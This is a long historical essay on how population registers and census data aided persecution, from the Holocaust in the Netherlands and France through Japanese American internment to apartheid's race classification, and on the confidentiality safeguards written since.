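Among Jews registered in Amsterdam, those born abroad survived more often than those born in the Netherlands, and avoiding registration cannot explain that difference. Part of the case that the register mattered rests on Seltzer and Anderson's explanation that Jewish refugees had a lower death rate because they had avoided registration, which doesn't fit this later finding. Tammes studied about 77,000 Jews on a list of Amsterdam residents from May 1941 and matched them by name and date of birth to lists of the dead. Between 74.3 and 75.3 percent had died, depending on how deaths from natural causes are counted. After adjusting for age, nationality, religion, class and family situation, Tammes estimated a survival chance of 34 percent for a foreign-born person, against 24 percent for an otherwise similar person born in the Netherlands.

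Tammes suggests that immigrants understood the Nazis' intentions better and were readier to hide or flee. German Jews also held positions on the Jewish Council, which could obtain temporary exemptions from deportation, and these may have given some of them time to find a hiding place. Outside Amsterdam, German Jews seem to have had no general advantage over Dutch Jews. About 14,500 Jews with German nationality had registered, so refugees can't have avoided registration in very large numbers.

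Other differences among registered people were much larger. By the same kind of estimate, a Jew married to a non-Jew had a 63 percent chance of surviving, a convert to Christianity 66 percent, and an unskilled worker 13 percent. Marriage to a non-Jew could bring an official exemption. Money and non-Jewish friends also mattered, because they helped people leave their registered address.

### The same register in different towns

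Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes made the most direct attempt to test the usual explanations. They recovered the lists of Jews that 306 Dutch municipalities had drawn up in 1941 and 1942, and matched the 126,619 names to a memorial book of the dead. They counted anyone they could not match as a survivor, so spelling mistakes slightly raised their average survival rate, to 29.6 percent compared with the accepted 27.1 percent.

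*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes 2006) reports survival rates town by town. Tiny communities produce extreme percentages, but the rates also differ widely among towns with hundreds or thousands of Jews.

| Town | Jews on the list or in the official count | Survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winschoten | 430 | 12% |
| Assen | 427 | 13% |
| Rotterdam | 8,368 | 24% |
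| Amsterdam | 77,252 | 25% |
| The Hague | 13,829 | 35% |
| Utrecht | 1,908 | 46% |
| Enschede | 1,264 | 52% |
| Tilburg | 326 | 64% |

All these towns registered Jews in the same way. Croes concludes that registration did not doom people, which is clearly right, and also that almost complete registration cannot explain the low national survival rate. The second conclusion goes further than the evidence. If the register had raised the death rate by 20 percentage points in every Dutch town, Winschoten and Tilburg would still differ by as much as they do. Registration can't explain the differences between towns, but it could still have lowered the national survival rate.

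A better test compares places where registration differed. Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*, compared registration and death rates in 21 countries or regions that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it, and did the same for all Dutch municipalities. He found that registration by itself had no significant effect. This counts against the claim that registration was essential, but it is weaker evidence against a moderate effect, because 21 cases are few and include eastern regions where the Germans shot people near their homes and had little use for a list.

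In Belgium, more careful registration may have led to more deaths. Every municipality compiled a separate register of Jews during the occupation, but Antwerp hired forty extra staff and updated its register daily. About 65 percent of Antwerp's Jews died, compared with 37 percent in Brussels and 35 percent in Liège. The historian Lieven Saerens attributes this partly to Antwerp's earlier registration of foreign Jews and its closer records of who had collected a yellow star. Antwerp's police were also more willing to help with arrests, so it's hard to know how much of the gap was due to registration.

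### Police, deception and hiding places

Croes and Tammes compared Jewish survival rates across the 47 Dutch municipalities with at least a hundred Jews. Survival rates were lower where more of the local policemen were pro-German. They were higher where there were more Catholics or more Jewish converts to Christianity, who probably connected other Jews to non-Jewish helpers. A pro-German mayor made no significant difference. Survival rates were also lower where deportations began later, the opposite of what one would expect if extra time had helped people to hide. Croes has no ready explanation for this.

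He thinks the hunt for people in hiding deserves more of the blame. At least 28,000 Jews hid in the Netherlands, and by his estimate the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them. The helpers included 54 Dutch Nazis who worked for bounties and brought in more than 8,000 Jews, though not all of these had been hiding. In Belgium, where about as many Jews hid, the comparable figure was at most 8,240. Griffioen and Zeller object that the Dutch figure includes people punished for other offences, such as breaking the curfew, and estimate that about a third of those in hiding were caught.

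Police effort varied. In the province of Utrecht, a loosely supervised branch of the Utrecht city detective force did most of the hunting for Jews and let many go, sometimes for money. Some of the other evidence is less convincing. Croes says that the security police in Amsterdam were ten times as successful as those in Maastricht, allowing for the number of Jews in each district. But he gives 5,094 arrests for Amsterdam and 52 for Maastricht, which suggest a gap of less than three times when measured against the Jews registered in each district. The gap stays below three even after allowing for people who came to the Maastricht district, the province of Limburg, to hide. Limburg's Jewish population rose by 46 percent during the Holocaust, according to JTA's *In eye of Nazi storm, Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (2014).

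Griffioen and Zeller put more weight on who controlled the deportations. In the Netherlands the German police ran them almost alone. After a general strike in February 1941 against the persecution of Jews in Amsterdam, the police tried to avoid open violence. They issued tens of thousands of provisional exemptions, which they later cancelled. They left Jewish labour camps alone until October 1942, then seized the workers and their families, more than 12,000 people, almost at once. From January 1943 they emptied hospitals and old people's homes. In Belgium the German police relied on violent raids, which frightened the remaining Jews into hiding.

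French police arrested two-thirds of the Jews deported from their country, a far higher share than in the Netherlands, so local police involvement alone cannot explain the national rates. The French government's cooperation made the first deportations larger, but it also made the Germans dependent on that cooperation. From October 1942, after protests by churches and pressure from the United States, the French government refused to continue mass arrests, and the deportations stopped for long periods.

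Timing also mattered for hiding. From late 1942, many Belgians and French people went into hiding to avoid forced labour in Germany, and the networks that helped them could also help Jews. Similar Dutch networks grew mainly after the strikes of April and May 1943, when most of the Jews who would die had already been deported. Croes replies that many Dutch Jews did try to hide early, and that from September 1942 about half of the Jews called up for deportation in Amsterdam failed to appear.

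The Germans then needed addresses to fetch these people from their homes, and this is probably where the register helped most. If the hunters caught about 12,000 people in hiding, then nearly nine in ten of those who died were not caught that way. The police took most of them from their homes, or from camps and institutions where they were already together.

The register was neither necessary for the deportations nor enough to produce the Dutch death rate. It probably made the deportations faster and easier to carry out, and the authorities overlooked fewer people because of it. How many more people died as a result is unknown, but the register seems to have mattered less than the occupation regime and the chances of hiding. For people in hiding, the identity card may have mattered more than the register, since it made every street check dangerous.

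### France: the police card file and René Carmille

Nobody knew how many Jews lived in France in 1940, because the state had last counted people by religion in 1872. The authorities ordered Jews to report themselves. Xavier Vallat, who ran Jewish affairs for the Vichy government, guessed that about a tenth had not done so, though there is no sign of this in the number of people in mixed marriages who registered. If Vallat was roughly right, a government without a suitable register could still use threats to list perhaps nine-tenths of the people it was looking for. A register like the Dutch one would have added some of the remaining tenth.

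In Paris, the police official André Tulard organised the answers into a card index, which clerks sorted by hand and could search by name, address, nationality or occupation. A police department kept the index for Paris and its surroundings constantly up to date, as Tammes notes, while records in the provinces often lacked details or contained misspelt addresses.

The Tulard file was the basis of the largest round-up in wartime France. On 16 and 17 July 1942 the Paris police went out with some 27,000 cards for foreign and stateless Jews and arrested about 13,000 people. Without the cards, the police would surely have arrested fewer. But about half the people they were looking for escaped, many because warnings had leaked. When the SS took over the Italian zone in southern France in 1943, it had no lists. Its men seized people in the street and deported the men who were circumcised.

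Popular histories of the French records concentrate instead on René Carmille, an army comptroller and punched-card enthusiast who set up Vichy's national statistical service in 1941. The journalist Timandra Harkness presents him as a saboteur who took on the job of tabulating the census of Jews, deliberately never finished it, and secretly used his machines to prepare for the mobilisation of French troops against Germany. He also supplied false papers to agents and fugitives. Some versions add that he altered the machines so they could never punch the column identifying Jews. The Gestapo arrested him in February 1944 and tortured him for two days, and he died in Dachau in January 1945.

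Seltzer and Anderson group Carmille with Lentz as officials driven by opportunism and professional zeal. Citing a 1996 report by a commission under the historian René Rémond, they say Carmille took advantage of the occupation to propose major new data collections, which exposed Jews to further risk.

Harkness's own account partly supports the charge. Carmille proposed a national census that would identify Jews, and he offered to process the separate Jewish census. Officials began sending him its 140,000 forms in 1942. His occupational census of July 1941 asked people whether they were "of Jewish race".

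The two portraits of Carmille are easier to reconcile if they describe different years. He could have promoted the system in 1941, out of ambition or as cover for the mobilisation plan, and later obstructed its use against Jews. His failure to finish is consistent with sabotage but doesn't prove it. Many of the people he had to trace were born abroad or in annexed Alsace and had no identity number, which would have slowed an obedient official too. But a sensible saboteur would have given any instruction to work slowly orally, so the absence of a written order wouldn't rule out sabotage.

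Whatever his motives, the delay cannot have saved many people in Paris, where the police had Tulard's cards, so the popular claim that he saved tens of thousands looks doubtful. In the provinces, the delay may have saved lives, because a finished national index might have made the later arrests more thorough. There is no good way to count how many.

### Norway

In Norway, where the death rate was close to Belgium's, the authorities made all Jews fill in a form in early 1942 and gave them identity papers marked with a "J". That September, police began arresting Jews in the street, and hundreds of others fled to neutral Sweden. The government then ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to report their address to the police, who used the addresses to arrest more than 500 people.

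Gunnar Jahn, the respected head of Norwegian statistics, planned a large new system of population data, and Seltzer and Anderson criticise him for the same reasons they criticise Carmille. But the police did not need such a system to find a small Jewish population that largely obeyed the order to report. Being able to cross into Sweden helped those who escaped more than any gap in the records did.

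### Attempts to break the systems

The officials who kept the records rarely refused openly. During the strike of February 1941, about 7 percent of Amsterdam's civil servants and 39 percent of its municipal workmen stopped work. Wynia's Week's *Ambtelijk verzet tegen Jodenvervolging was zeldzaam en opvallend* reports that only one person from the city secretariat, a contract worker, joined them. The secretariat included the population register and was registering Jews at the time. Lentz himself asked to resign in 1943, but his superiors refused, according to an archive file listed by EHRI as *Stukken betreffende de afwijzing van de ontslagaanvrage van J.L. Lentz*.

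Quiet sabotage was safer and sometimes worked. At Westerbork, the transit camp from which most trains left for the death camps, the Germans assigned people caught in hiding to a punishment category that meant early deportation. The police marked their identity cards or call-up papers with an "S". Jewish clerks in the camp office warned some of the new arrivals, who got rid of the marked papers before registering. In April 1943 the police put a stop to this by sending lists directly to the camp. The clerks had gained time for some people, though most prisoners at Westerbork faced deportation eventually.

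Forgers could beat the identity card despite its design. Alice Cohn, a German Jewish graphic artist who had fled to the Netherlands in 1936, worked with blank cards, swapped photographs and changed personal details. She saved hundreds of people, according to the National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries*. That is a large number for one forger, but small beside the 28,000 or more people who hid. A check against the official files could still expose her cards, so resistance groups began to attack the files.

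On the evening of 27 March 1943, nine members of a group that produced false cards entered the Amsterdam population registry dressed as policemen. Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* describes how they overpowered the guards, emptied the filing cabinets onto the floor, poured a flammable liquid over the papers and set off explosives. The raid had less effect than they had hoped, according to TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam*, and the Germans executed twelve people.

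The attack did not stop the deportations. Police arrested about 17,000 Jews in Amsterdam in three more raids between June and September. Anne Frank House's *Last raids in Amsterdam* recounts that in the first of these, police closed off whole neighbourhoods and used loudspeaker cars to order Jews to assembly points. This method hardly required a card index. Burning records was therefore a better way to protect people with false papers than to protect people who still lived openly as Jews.

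Destroying a list also gave little protection if the occupiers had time to make another. When Italian forces withdrew from Athens in 1943, they destroyed their lists of the city's Jews, and Rabbi Elia Barzilai refused to provide a replacement. The Germans ordered Jews to register at the synagogue instead, and deported Jews from the city in March 1944.

The Dutch resistance also asked the government in exile in London to destroy the receipts in The Hague. On the afternoon of 11 April 1944, six British Mosquito bombers attacked the building that held them. The bombs killed 59 of the staff, including some who had been secretly altering records so that false cards would pass the checks. The loss of the files made it much easier to forge cards and look after people in hiding, but by then the Germans had deported most of the Jews they would deport from the Netherlands.

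## Census confidentiality: the American failure of 1942 and the protections written since

The United States government used its 1940 census to help intern about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, despite a legal promise of confidentiality. Internment was a far lesser wrong than the murders in Europe, but the case is a useful test of how well such promises protect people. In occupied Europe, foreign rulers took over records that other governments had compiled, whereas here an elected government used its own.

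### The promise of 1929

Under the census law of 1929, officials could use census information only for "the statistical purposes for which it is supplied", and only sworn census employees could examine an individual's return. The law also prohibited using the information to the detriment of the person it concerned.

The pressure to remove these protections began two years before the United States entered the war (Anderson and Seltzer, *Discussion*, 2006). The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had asked the Census Bureau for information about people under investigation, including a Japanese American, and the Census Bureau had repeatedly refused to provide it. In late 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed opening individual returns to investigators. Census Director Austin opposed the plan, and its backers dropped it early in 1940 because it might have made people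 less willing to answer the census and was unwise in an election year.

Austin had to retire in early 1941. Within days, his successor, J. C. Capt, was working to give the intelligence agencies the access Austin had denied them. A bill to allow this passed the Senate that year but stalled in the House. Both directors worked under the same 1929 law, so the protection evidently depended in large part on who was in charge.

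### From census cards to exclusion orders

Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the Census Bureau issued the first of several special reports on people of Japanese ancestry. It could work this quickly because the 1940 census had asked about race and the answers were already on punched cards. The Bureau soon made a duplicate set of the cards for everyone recorded as Japanese, nearly 127,000 people.

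In January 1942 the Census Bureau supplied counts of Japanese Americans by census tract, a small district of a city or county. President Roosevelt signed the order that authorised their removal on 19 February. Later that month the Bureau sent one of its most senior statisticians, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help the Army. It also provided maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. On 21 March, before Congress had changed the confidentiality law, the Bureau's director, J. C. Capt, told Dedrick by telegram to do the job "without being hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices".

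The War Department's *Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast* (1943), the Army's favourable account of its own operation, describes how the Army used the data. The Army called the census the most important single source of information before the removals began, and based its general plan on special tables that the Bureau had prepared from the duplicate cards. The figures were nearly two years old, but good enough for estimating how many people to expect in each city or group of counties. For orders clearing particular districts, planners often corrected the figures with other sources, including recent surveys by military intelligence.

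The Army instead got its names through registration. Each order required the residents to report to a control station, where social workers wrote down every person's name, age, birthplace, education and occupation, and gave the head of the family a numbered tag. These forms became the basic record of the people interned. The authorities in Norway and much of occupied Europe also obtained their lists largely by ordering people to register.

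LAist's *Yes, The Census Bureau Helped Make Japanese American Internment Possible* attributes the speed of the detentions largely to information from census officials. This is convincing for the planning, since the cards spared the Army a survey of its own. But the census was probably not necessary for finding the families. A 1940 law had already required resident foreigners to register with the federal government, and it covered immigrants from Japan because they could not become citizens. In the Army's tables for California, Oregon, Washington and Arizona, foreigners headed 81 percent of the Japanese families. Most of the American-born were missing from the register, but half of them were about 17 or younger and so usually lived with their parents. Using the register without the census, the government could have reached most of the households, perhaps some weeks later.

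The block maps did not identify anyone by name. Seltzer and Anderson report a general agreement that the Bureau violated the spirit of the confidentiality laws, if not the letter. It is doubtful that the Bureau complied even with the letter, because the 1929 law also prohibited using the information to the detriment of the people who supplied it, and the Army wanted the maps so that it could remove those people. A defender of the Bureau could reply that a count for a block is not information about any particular person.

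### The Second War Powers Act and the list of 1943

Capt kept trying to have the confidentiality rules lifted. Four days after Pearl Harbor he proposed an executive order, without success. The budget director then refused to include a repeal in the administration's war-powers bill, so Capt had it sent to a House committee as an amendment. It became law on 27 March 1942 as Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act, which allowed the Commerce Secretary, who oversaw the Bureau, to give individual returns to other agencies for use in the war.

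Newspapers reported at the time that officials wanted the names to catch Japanese Americans who had evaded the removals. For decades the Census Bureau maintained that it had never supplied any names. In 2007 Anderson, a historian, and Seltzer, a statistician, announced evidence that it had. The Bureau had no record of the disclosure, but copies of the correspondence had survived in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk.

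On 4 August 1943 the Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked on behalf of the Secret Service for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Census Bureau complied within seven days, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. The list had 79 names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans’ data* (2007). The official reason was a threat against Roosevelt, but the threat was 17 months old and the man who made it was in hospital with schizophrenia.

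Seltzer thought the quick reply suggested "a well-established path" and therefore earlier disclosures. That is possible, but the Bureau already had a separate set of cards for Japanese Americans, which would have made this small request easy to fill. The researchers also found five later requests from investigators, none about Japanese Americans, and no sign of a similar list for the West Coast.

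A Bureau spokeswoman, Christa Jones, responded that the disclosure had been legal and that privacy protections had become much stronger. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director, called the evidence convincing. In 2000, against the advice of some senior staff, he had apologised for the release of neighbourhood data. He explains in *Statistics in the National Interest* that he apologised mainly to protect the census then under way, because he feared distrust would keep people from returning their forms. He adds that he would have worded the apology differently if he had known about the names.

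Releasing the names was the more obvious breach of confidentiality, but the counts and the loan of Dedrick did much more harm. The people on the list lived outside the area the Army cleared, and the researchers did not know whether the Secret Service had watched any of them. The Bureau provided mesodata (counts for small areas) and expertise for the internment of 120,000 people on the West Coast, and confidentiality rules hardly covered either. Congress had already suspended the rules by the time the Secret Service wanted microdata (records of individuals).

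### Five kinds of safeguard

Seltzer and Anderson sort the possible protections into five types. They consider few of them absolute but argue that each can make misuse more expensive or politically harder.

| Type | Example | Main cost | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substantive | Not recording religion | Discrimination is harder to measure | The state uses another trait or takes a new count |
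| Methodological | Surveying a sample, or adding errors to the results | Less accurate figures for small areas | Places where a group is concentrated still stand out |
| Organisational | Keeping names and answers in separate files | Slower and more expensive work | One authority gains control of all the files |
| Legal | A confidentiality law | Fewer useful exchanges of data | Legislators suspend it or officials ignore it |
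| Ethical | A professional code | Conflict with superiors | The government appoints someone more willing |

### Keeping files apart: France in 1974 and Germany in 1983

Seltzer and Anderson describe a survey that separated names from answers by using three files: one of anonymous answers, one of identities, and a "bridge" that connected them. The researchers kept the bridge file abroad, where courts in their own country could not order them to produce it. This is good protection against a domestic court or police force, provided nobody keeps a copy at home.

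Keeping a register in many local offices is a weaker protection. Seltzer and Anderson cite the deliberately decentralised Dutch register as a safeguard, but the Dutch registers of 1941 were local too, and the German police collected a list from each municipality.

In France, a plan to link government files led to a new law. The national statistical institute, successor to René Carmille's wartime service, was developing a system called SAFARI. It would have linked records across government departments using each person's identity number, which was based on the one Carmille had introduced. On 21 March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed the plan under a headline that translates as "Safari, or the hunt for the French". The prime minister, Pierre Messmer, halted the linking of files between ministries within days, and a commission began work on general rules.

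The result was the data-protection law of 6 January 1978. It set up an independent authority, the CNIL, which had to give an opinion before a public body could automate a file on individuals. The CNIL could delay a file by giving an unfavourable opinion, because the government then needed the agreement of the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to go ahead. In 2004, however, parliament allowed the government to disregard the CNIL's opinion on police and state-security files, provided it obtains and publishes that opinion.

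West Germany planned a census for April 1983. Its census law would have let municipalities compare the answers with their registers of residents and correct the registers, so a reply given for statistics could have consequences for the person who gave it. Many people called for a boycott, and the Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census two weeks before it was due to start.

In its judgment of 15 December 1983, the court accepted most of the questions but struck down the comparison with the registers. The judges reasoned that people who cannot tell what the authorities know about them may stop using their freedoms, for example by staying away from a protest. They derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of dignity and personality. This right means that people should in principle decide how others use their personal data. The judges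 added that no item of data is trivial once it can be processed automatically, because a harmless fact can become revealing when someone links it to other facts.

This was difficult for censuses, because statisticians can't list in advance everything they will use the answers to study. The court allowed broad statistical use but required that the data be kept strictly separate from administration and that names be removed early. Data could then pass from the registers to the statisticians but not back. Germany held the postponed census in 1987 under a new law.

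A rule like this would have prohibited copying the supplementary cards of 1939 into police registers. An ordinary majority in parliament can't repeal it, which is an advantage over the American law of 1929, but it still depends on the government obeying judges.

Public distrust of a census can be followed by more linking of records. In the Netherlands, distrust was so strong that the government indefinitely postponed the census due in 1981. *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States* (El-Badry and Swanson, 2007) describes how the Dutch statistical office later compiled a substitute for 2001 from surveys and administrative records. People who had objected to filling in a census form were then counted from files the state already had.

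### Leaving the question out

A government cannot hand over information it never recorded. Dutch censuses asked about religion until the last one in 1971, so Seltzer and Anderson are wrong that the Dutch authorities removed the question from the census soon after the war. They write that the authorities also removed religion from the population register, and their source for both claims seems to be a private communication.

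Article 31 of France's 1978 law prohibited storing computer data that revealed a person's racial origin, trade-union membership, or political, philosophical or religious opinions, unless the person consented. The government could make other exceptions by decree on grounds of public interest.

Governments also find it hard to know what information to avoid collecting. Persecutors usually choose their victims by race, ethnicity, religion, ancestry or language, but Seltzer and Anderson note that some have targeted city residents, educated people or even everyone who could read. No government could run schools or deliver letters without such information.

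The most serious objection is that discrimination is hard to prove if nobody counts the groups that suffer from it. The Population Reference Bureau's *Politics and Science in Census Taking* explains that officials and activists looking for better ways to enforce the American civil rights laws of the 1960s came to favour comparing a group's share of jobs or other positions with its share of the population. If a minority makes up 20 percent of the qualified workers in a city but 2 percent of a large employer's staff, the gap needs an explanation. Without figures on ethnicity, each rejected applicant can point only to their own case.

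Records can also help to expose or punish an atrocity. The journalist Ida B. Wells used statistics to mobilise opposition to lynching in the 1890s, and prosecutors used population data at the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. If a state has never counted a minority, it can more easily deny that people from that minority have disappeared.

One reply is to use substitutes, as French researchers do when they study discrimination by asking where people's parents were born or by sending employers identical job applications under different names. France's Constitutional Council endorsed a version of this approach in 2007, when it ruled that studies of diversity could use objective facts but could not be based on ethnic or racial origin. The substitutes work reasonably well for immigrants and their children but less well for later generations. A file of parents' birthplaces would still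 be useful to a government that wanted to expel people of foreign descent.

A better reply, at least for national figures, is to survey a sample. In the invented town of 50,000 people, a survey of one person in twenty would include about 25 of the 500 members of the target group. The same survey repeated across the country would measure a gap in wages or housing quite precisely, but the police could not use it to find the town's other 475 members. A sample is less useful for proving discrimination by a particular employer or school, which would require separate figures for that institution.

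This does not settle the dispute, partly because minorities disagree about whether they want more detailed categories. Those who want them also value them as recognition. Still, the case for measuring inequality is much stronger than the case for recording religion or ethnicity beside every name and address in a register.

### Blurring the answers

Statistical offices can also collect sensitive answers but publish them in a less exact form, for example by swapping some answers between records, merging categories, or adding small errors. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Protecting The Statistics* (2018) announced a new confidentiality system for the 2020 census. The system uses differential privacy, which adds random errors to the tables so that the results would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's answers were included. Larger random errors protect privacy better but make the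 figures for small places less reliable.

Adding noise to published counts protects an individual much better than it protects a group. Suppose that 60 members of a targeted group live on one block and none on the next, and the census office adds or subtracts up to five people from each count. The published figures might be 57 and 3, and the police would still know which block to search. The noise would hide one isolated family, but it would have made the maps of 1942 only slightly less useful to the Army. The Bureau also keeps the original answers, so noise in the tables is no protection against a government that can order the Bureau to hand over those answers.

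### Laws and their exceptions

American census answers became confidential again after the wartime provision expired in 1947. In 1954 this protection became part of the present census law, Title 13 of the US Code. As of 2019, employees who disclosed an individual's answers faced up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000, according to LAist.

Seltzer and Anderson note that American war-powers laws set census confidentiality aside in both world wars. In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the Patriot Act gave investigators a way to obtain individual records from the federal education statistics agency. But fourteen months later, Congress passed a law that strengthened and standardised confidentiality across statistical agencies.

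Europe's main rules are now in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 5 requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes (purpose limitation). The data must also be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes (data minimisation). Article 9 generally bans processing data about racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinions, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone.

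The regulation treats reusing data for statistics as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place. But according to its preamble, statistical use excludes using the data or the results to support decisions about a particular person. As in the German judgment, data may move from administration to statistics.

These rules would prevent much casual reuse of data. A town hall that collected data on religion for church taxes could not lawfully pass it to an immigration office merely because someone there asked. But Article 9 has an exception for "substantial public interest" based on national or EU law, and Article 23 lets legislators restrict many of the rights and duties for purposes such as national security. Such laws must be necessary and proportionate, but that requirement helps only as long as independent courts can enforce it. The GDPR does not cover national-security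 activities that fall outside EU law, and the police have separate rules.

Like the American confidentiality rules of 1942, the GDPR would normally not cover a count of several hundred members of a minority on a city block. Its purpose limitation rule may keep a minister from obtaining the names, but it does not prevent the statistical office from publishing a map of those counts.

### Professional ethics and the person in charge

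In 1994 the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics. European statisticians had drawn up the first version after the fall of communism, when several countries were rebuilding their statistical offices. Under the sixth principle, data about individuals must be kept strictly confidential and be used only for statistical purposes. The UN General Assembly endorsed the principles in 2014, but they are not legally binding.

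Seltzer and Anderson hope that such codes will keep statisticians from drifting into harmful work out of ambition or professional zeal, and give people something to rally around when laws fail. The Census Bureau's refusals before 1941 offer some support for this. A code would probably have done less to restrain Capt, who wanted "official and public recognition" for the Bureau's part in the war effort. He was also willing to ignore the confidentiality law before Congress had changed it, so an unenforceable principle might not have stopped him.

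El-Badry and Swanson therefore propose taking the Census Bureau out of the executive branch and putting it under a permanent, non-political board, as with the Federal Reserve. This would make it harder to replace the director with a more compliant one, but it would not have stopped Congress from passing section 1402.

### The Arab American tables

The newer American rules were tested after the September 11 attacks. In August 2002 the Census Bureau gave homeland-security officials a table of cities with at least a thousand residents of Arab ancestry. In December 2003 it gave them a second table, more than a thousand pages long, that divided people by postal code and into nine groups, such as Egyptian, Iraqi and Palestinian. The Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained documents about the tables in July 2004 and published them in *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census*.

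A customs official had explained in an email that the figures would help choose languages for airport signs about declaring currency. El-Badry and Swanson ask why this required data by postal code and data on cities without airports, when by their figures 98 percent of Arab Americans spoke fluent English. Ancestry was also an odd choice, because the census had asked people which language they spoke at home, which would have been a better guide. EPIC found no indication that the department had requested similar information about other ethnic groups.

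There is no evidence, however, that anyone used the tables against Arab Americans. The Bureau's director, Louis Kincannon, said that a junior homeland-security employee could not use the Bureau's public website and had asked a junior Bureau employee for help. The figures were already public, and the tables were much less detailed than the block maps of 1942 because a postal code usually covers thousands of people.

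No law prevented the release. The ancestry question had gone only to a sample of households, but Seltzer and Anderson had warned in 2001 that samples could still produce usable mesodata if an office published results for small areas. The Bureau's deputy director, Hermann Habermann, said the Bureau had no authority to decide which organisation got which information, according to Privacy International's *US census data on Arab-Americans given to Department of Homeland Security*. Senior staff began asking about the purpose of the second table in April 2004, four months after its release. The Bureau announced only after the disclosure that it would stop preparing tables on ethnic and other sensitive groups for law enforcement and intelligence agencies. It also appointed a privacy officer, and the customs service tightened its own policy on such requests.

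Statisticians still disagreed about the principle. Prewitt agrees with Habermann that an agency can't withhold data merely because a policy based on them might harm a group, since almost every tax or benefit leaves some group worse off. But he would have refused this request because it would make Arab Americans and others less willing to answer the census, which he calls "mission harm." Anderson and Seltzer reply that using the census to single out an ethnic group for the security services is unrelated to distributing costs and benefits, and that statisticians have a special duty to prevent it.

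Prewitt's test is easier for a director to apply, but it does not count against a release that stays secret, however much it harms the people concerned, because such a release does not reduce public trust. The Bureau's help to homeland security stayed secret for almost two years. Anderson and Seltzer's test avoids this problem, but it requires officials to judge the motives of another department, which may well lie about them.

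If the Census Bureau had refused the customs service's request, it would have protected its own reputation more than anyone's address, because the same figures were available online. By 2007 Prewitt considered the census a poor source for surveillance compared with the records of credit-card companies and electronic tollbooths. The merging of other federal files since 2025 has made the census even less important for that purpose.

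## South Africa and Rwanda up to 1994: race and ethnicity on identity papers

South Africa's Parliament passed the Population Registration Act in 1950 as part of apartheid, the system of racial separation that the National Party built after winning the 1948 election. People's answers in the 1951 census helped decide their legal race. The race in the register determined where a person could live, work and go to school. In Rwanda, officials wrote an ethnic group on every adult's identity card, and in 1994 killers used the cards to pick out Tutsi.

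Apartheid was a crime against humanity but not a genocide, whereas the genocide in Rwanda killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days. Both states, though, had been sorting their whole populations into groups for decades, and the classification itself did some of the harm.

### Deciding a person's race

South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 sorted people into Europeans, Asiatics, "coloured" people of mixed descent and "natives", meaning black Africans. In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of how classification systems affect people's lives, Bowker and Star (1999) explain that the census director first assigned each person's race from the census returns and could change it after a hearing. *The Book of Life* (2014), an article on the population register in the journal Kronos, finds that officials assigned a race to six million people in this way "with surprising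 success".

People were hard to classify when their looks, family and social circle suggested different races. At first the authorities ruled out descent as a test and used appearance and "general acceptance", meaning the race that other people took someone to be. Bowker and Star presume the reason was that nearly all white South Africans had some traceable black African ancestry. A strict descent rule could have reclassified many of the government's own voters.

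The test left much to the judgment of individual officials. Interviews averaged about twelve minutes, and the people waiting behind could hear the answers. Some officials asked whether a person ate porridge or slept on the floor, or felt the person's earlobes because they believed that black people had softer ones. Others pushed a pencil into a person's hair to see whether it stayed. By May 1956 officials had dealt with 18,469 disputed cases, classifying 1,182 people as white, 9,642 as coloured and 7,645 as black.

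People had thirty days to object, and an appeal took fourteen months on average. Some children studied by correspondence in the meantime, because attending a coloured school could later count as evidence that they were coloured. Judges upheld the board in only one of ten reported court cases on the merits of a reclassification. The boards were evidently often wrong even by their own rules, although people who could afford to go to court probably had the strongest cases.

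The reliance on acceptance also created a loophole. David Wong, who was born in China to Chinese parents, received a white identity card after his white neighbours swore that they accepted him as white. The government changed the law in response. By the late 1960s, according to *The Book of Life*, officials determined race by descent, which they read from the paperwork. WISER, a research institute in Johannesburg, adds that officials classified many babies born in the 1970s from the answers their parents had given in 1951.

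Once race depended on papers, reclassification could break up a family. Sandra Laing had white parents but brown skin. Her white boarding school expelled her when she was ten, and officials reclassified her as coloured, so she could legally live at home only as a registered servant. Two years later they reclassified her as white, but white parents still did not want her in their children's schools. As an adult she applied to be reclassified again so that she could live with a black man.

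### The pass book that did not work

Black South Africans had carried passes long before apartheid. A 1952 law replaced as many as 28 documents with a single "reference book", which recorded a person's jobs, tax payments and permission to be in a town. Its users called it the *dompas*, or "stupid pass". Black people needed special permission to stay in a white area for more than 72 hours, and employers could hire only people a state labour bureau had approved.

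Hendrik Verwoerd, the minister in charge and later prime minister, wanted a central bureau in Pretoria to hold everyone's fingerprints, so that people could not throw away a book with an unfavourable stamp and apply for another under a new name. Breckenridge (2014), in *Biometric State*, used the bureau's files to show that this plan failed almost immediately.

The failure was mostly due to there being more prints than the staff could process. An official warned in 1952 that nobody could reliably process more than 30 sets a day. At that rate, the prints of the country's 2.5 million black men would have taken one person about 83,000 working days, or more than 300 years. By March 1955 the bureau had collected over 1.2 million sets and classified only 300,000. The work was tedious and badly paid, and of the 96 people the bureau hired for training in 1954, only 12 stayed.

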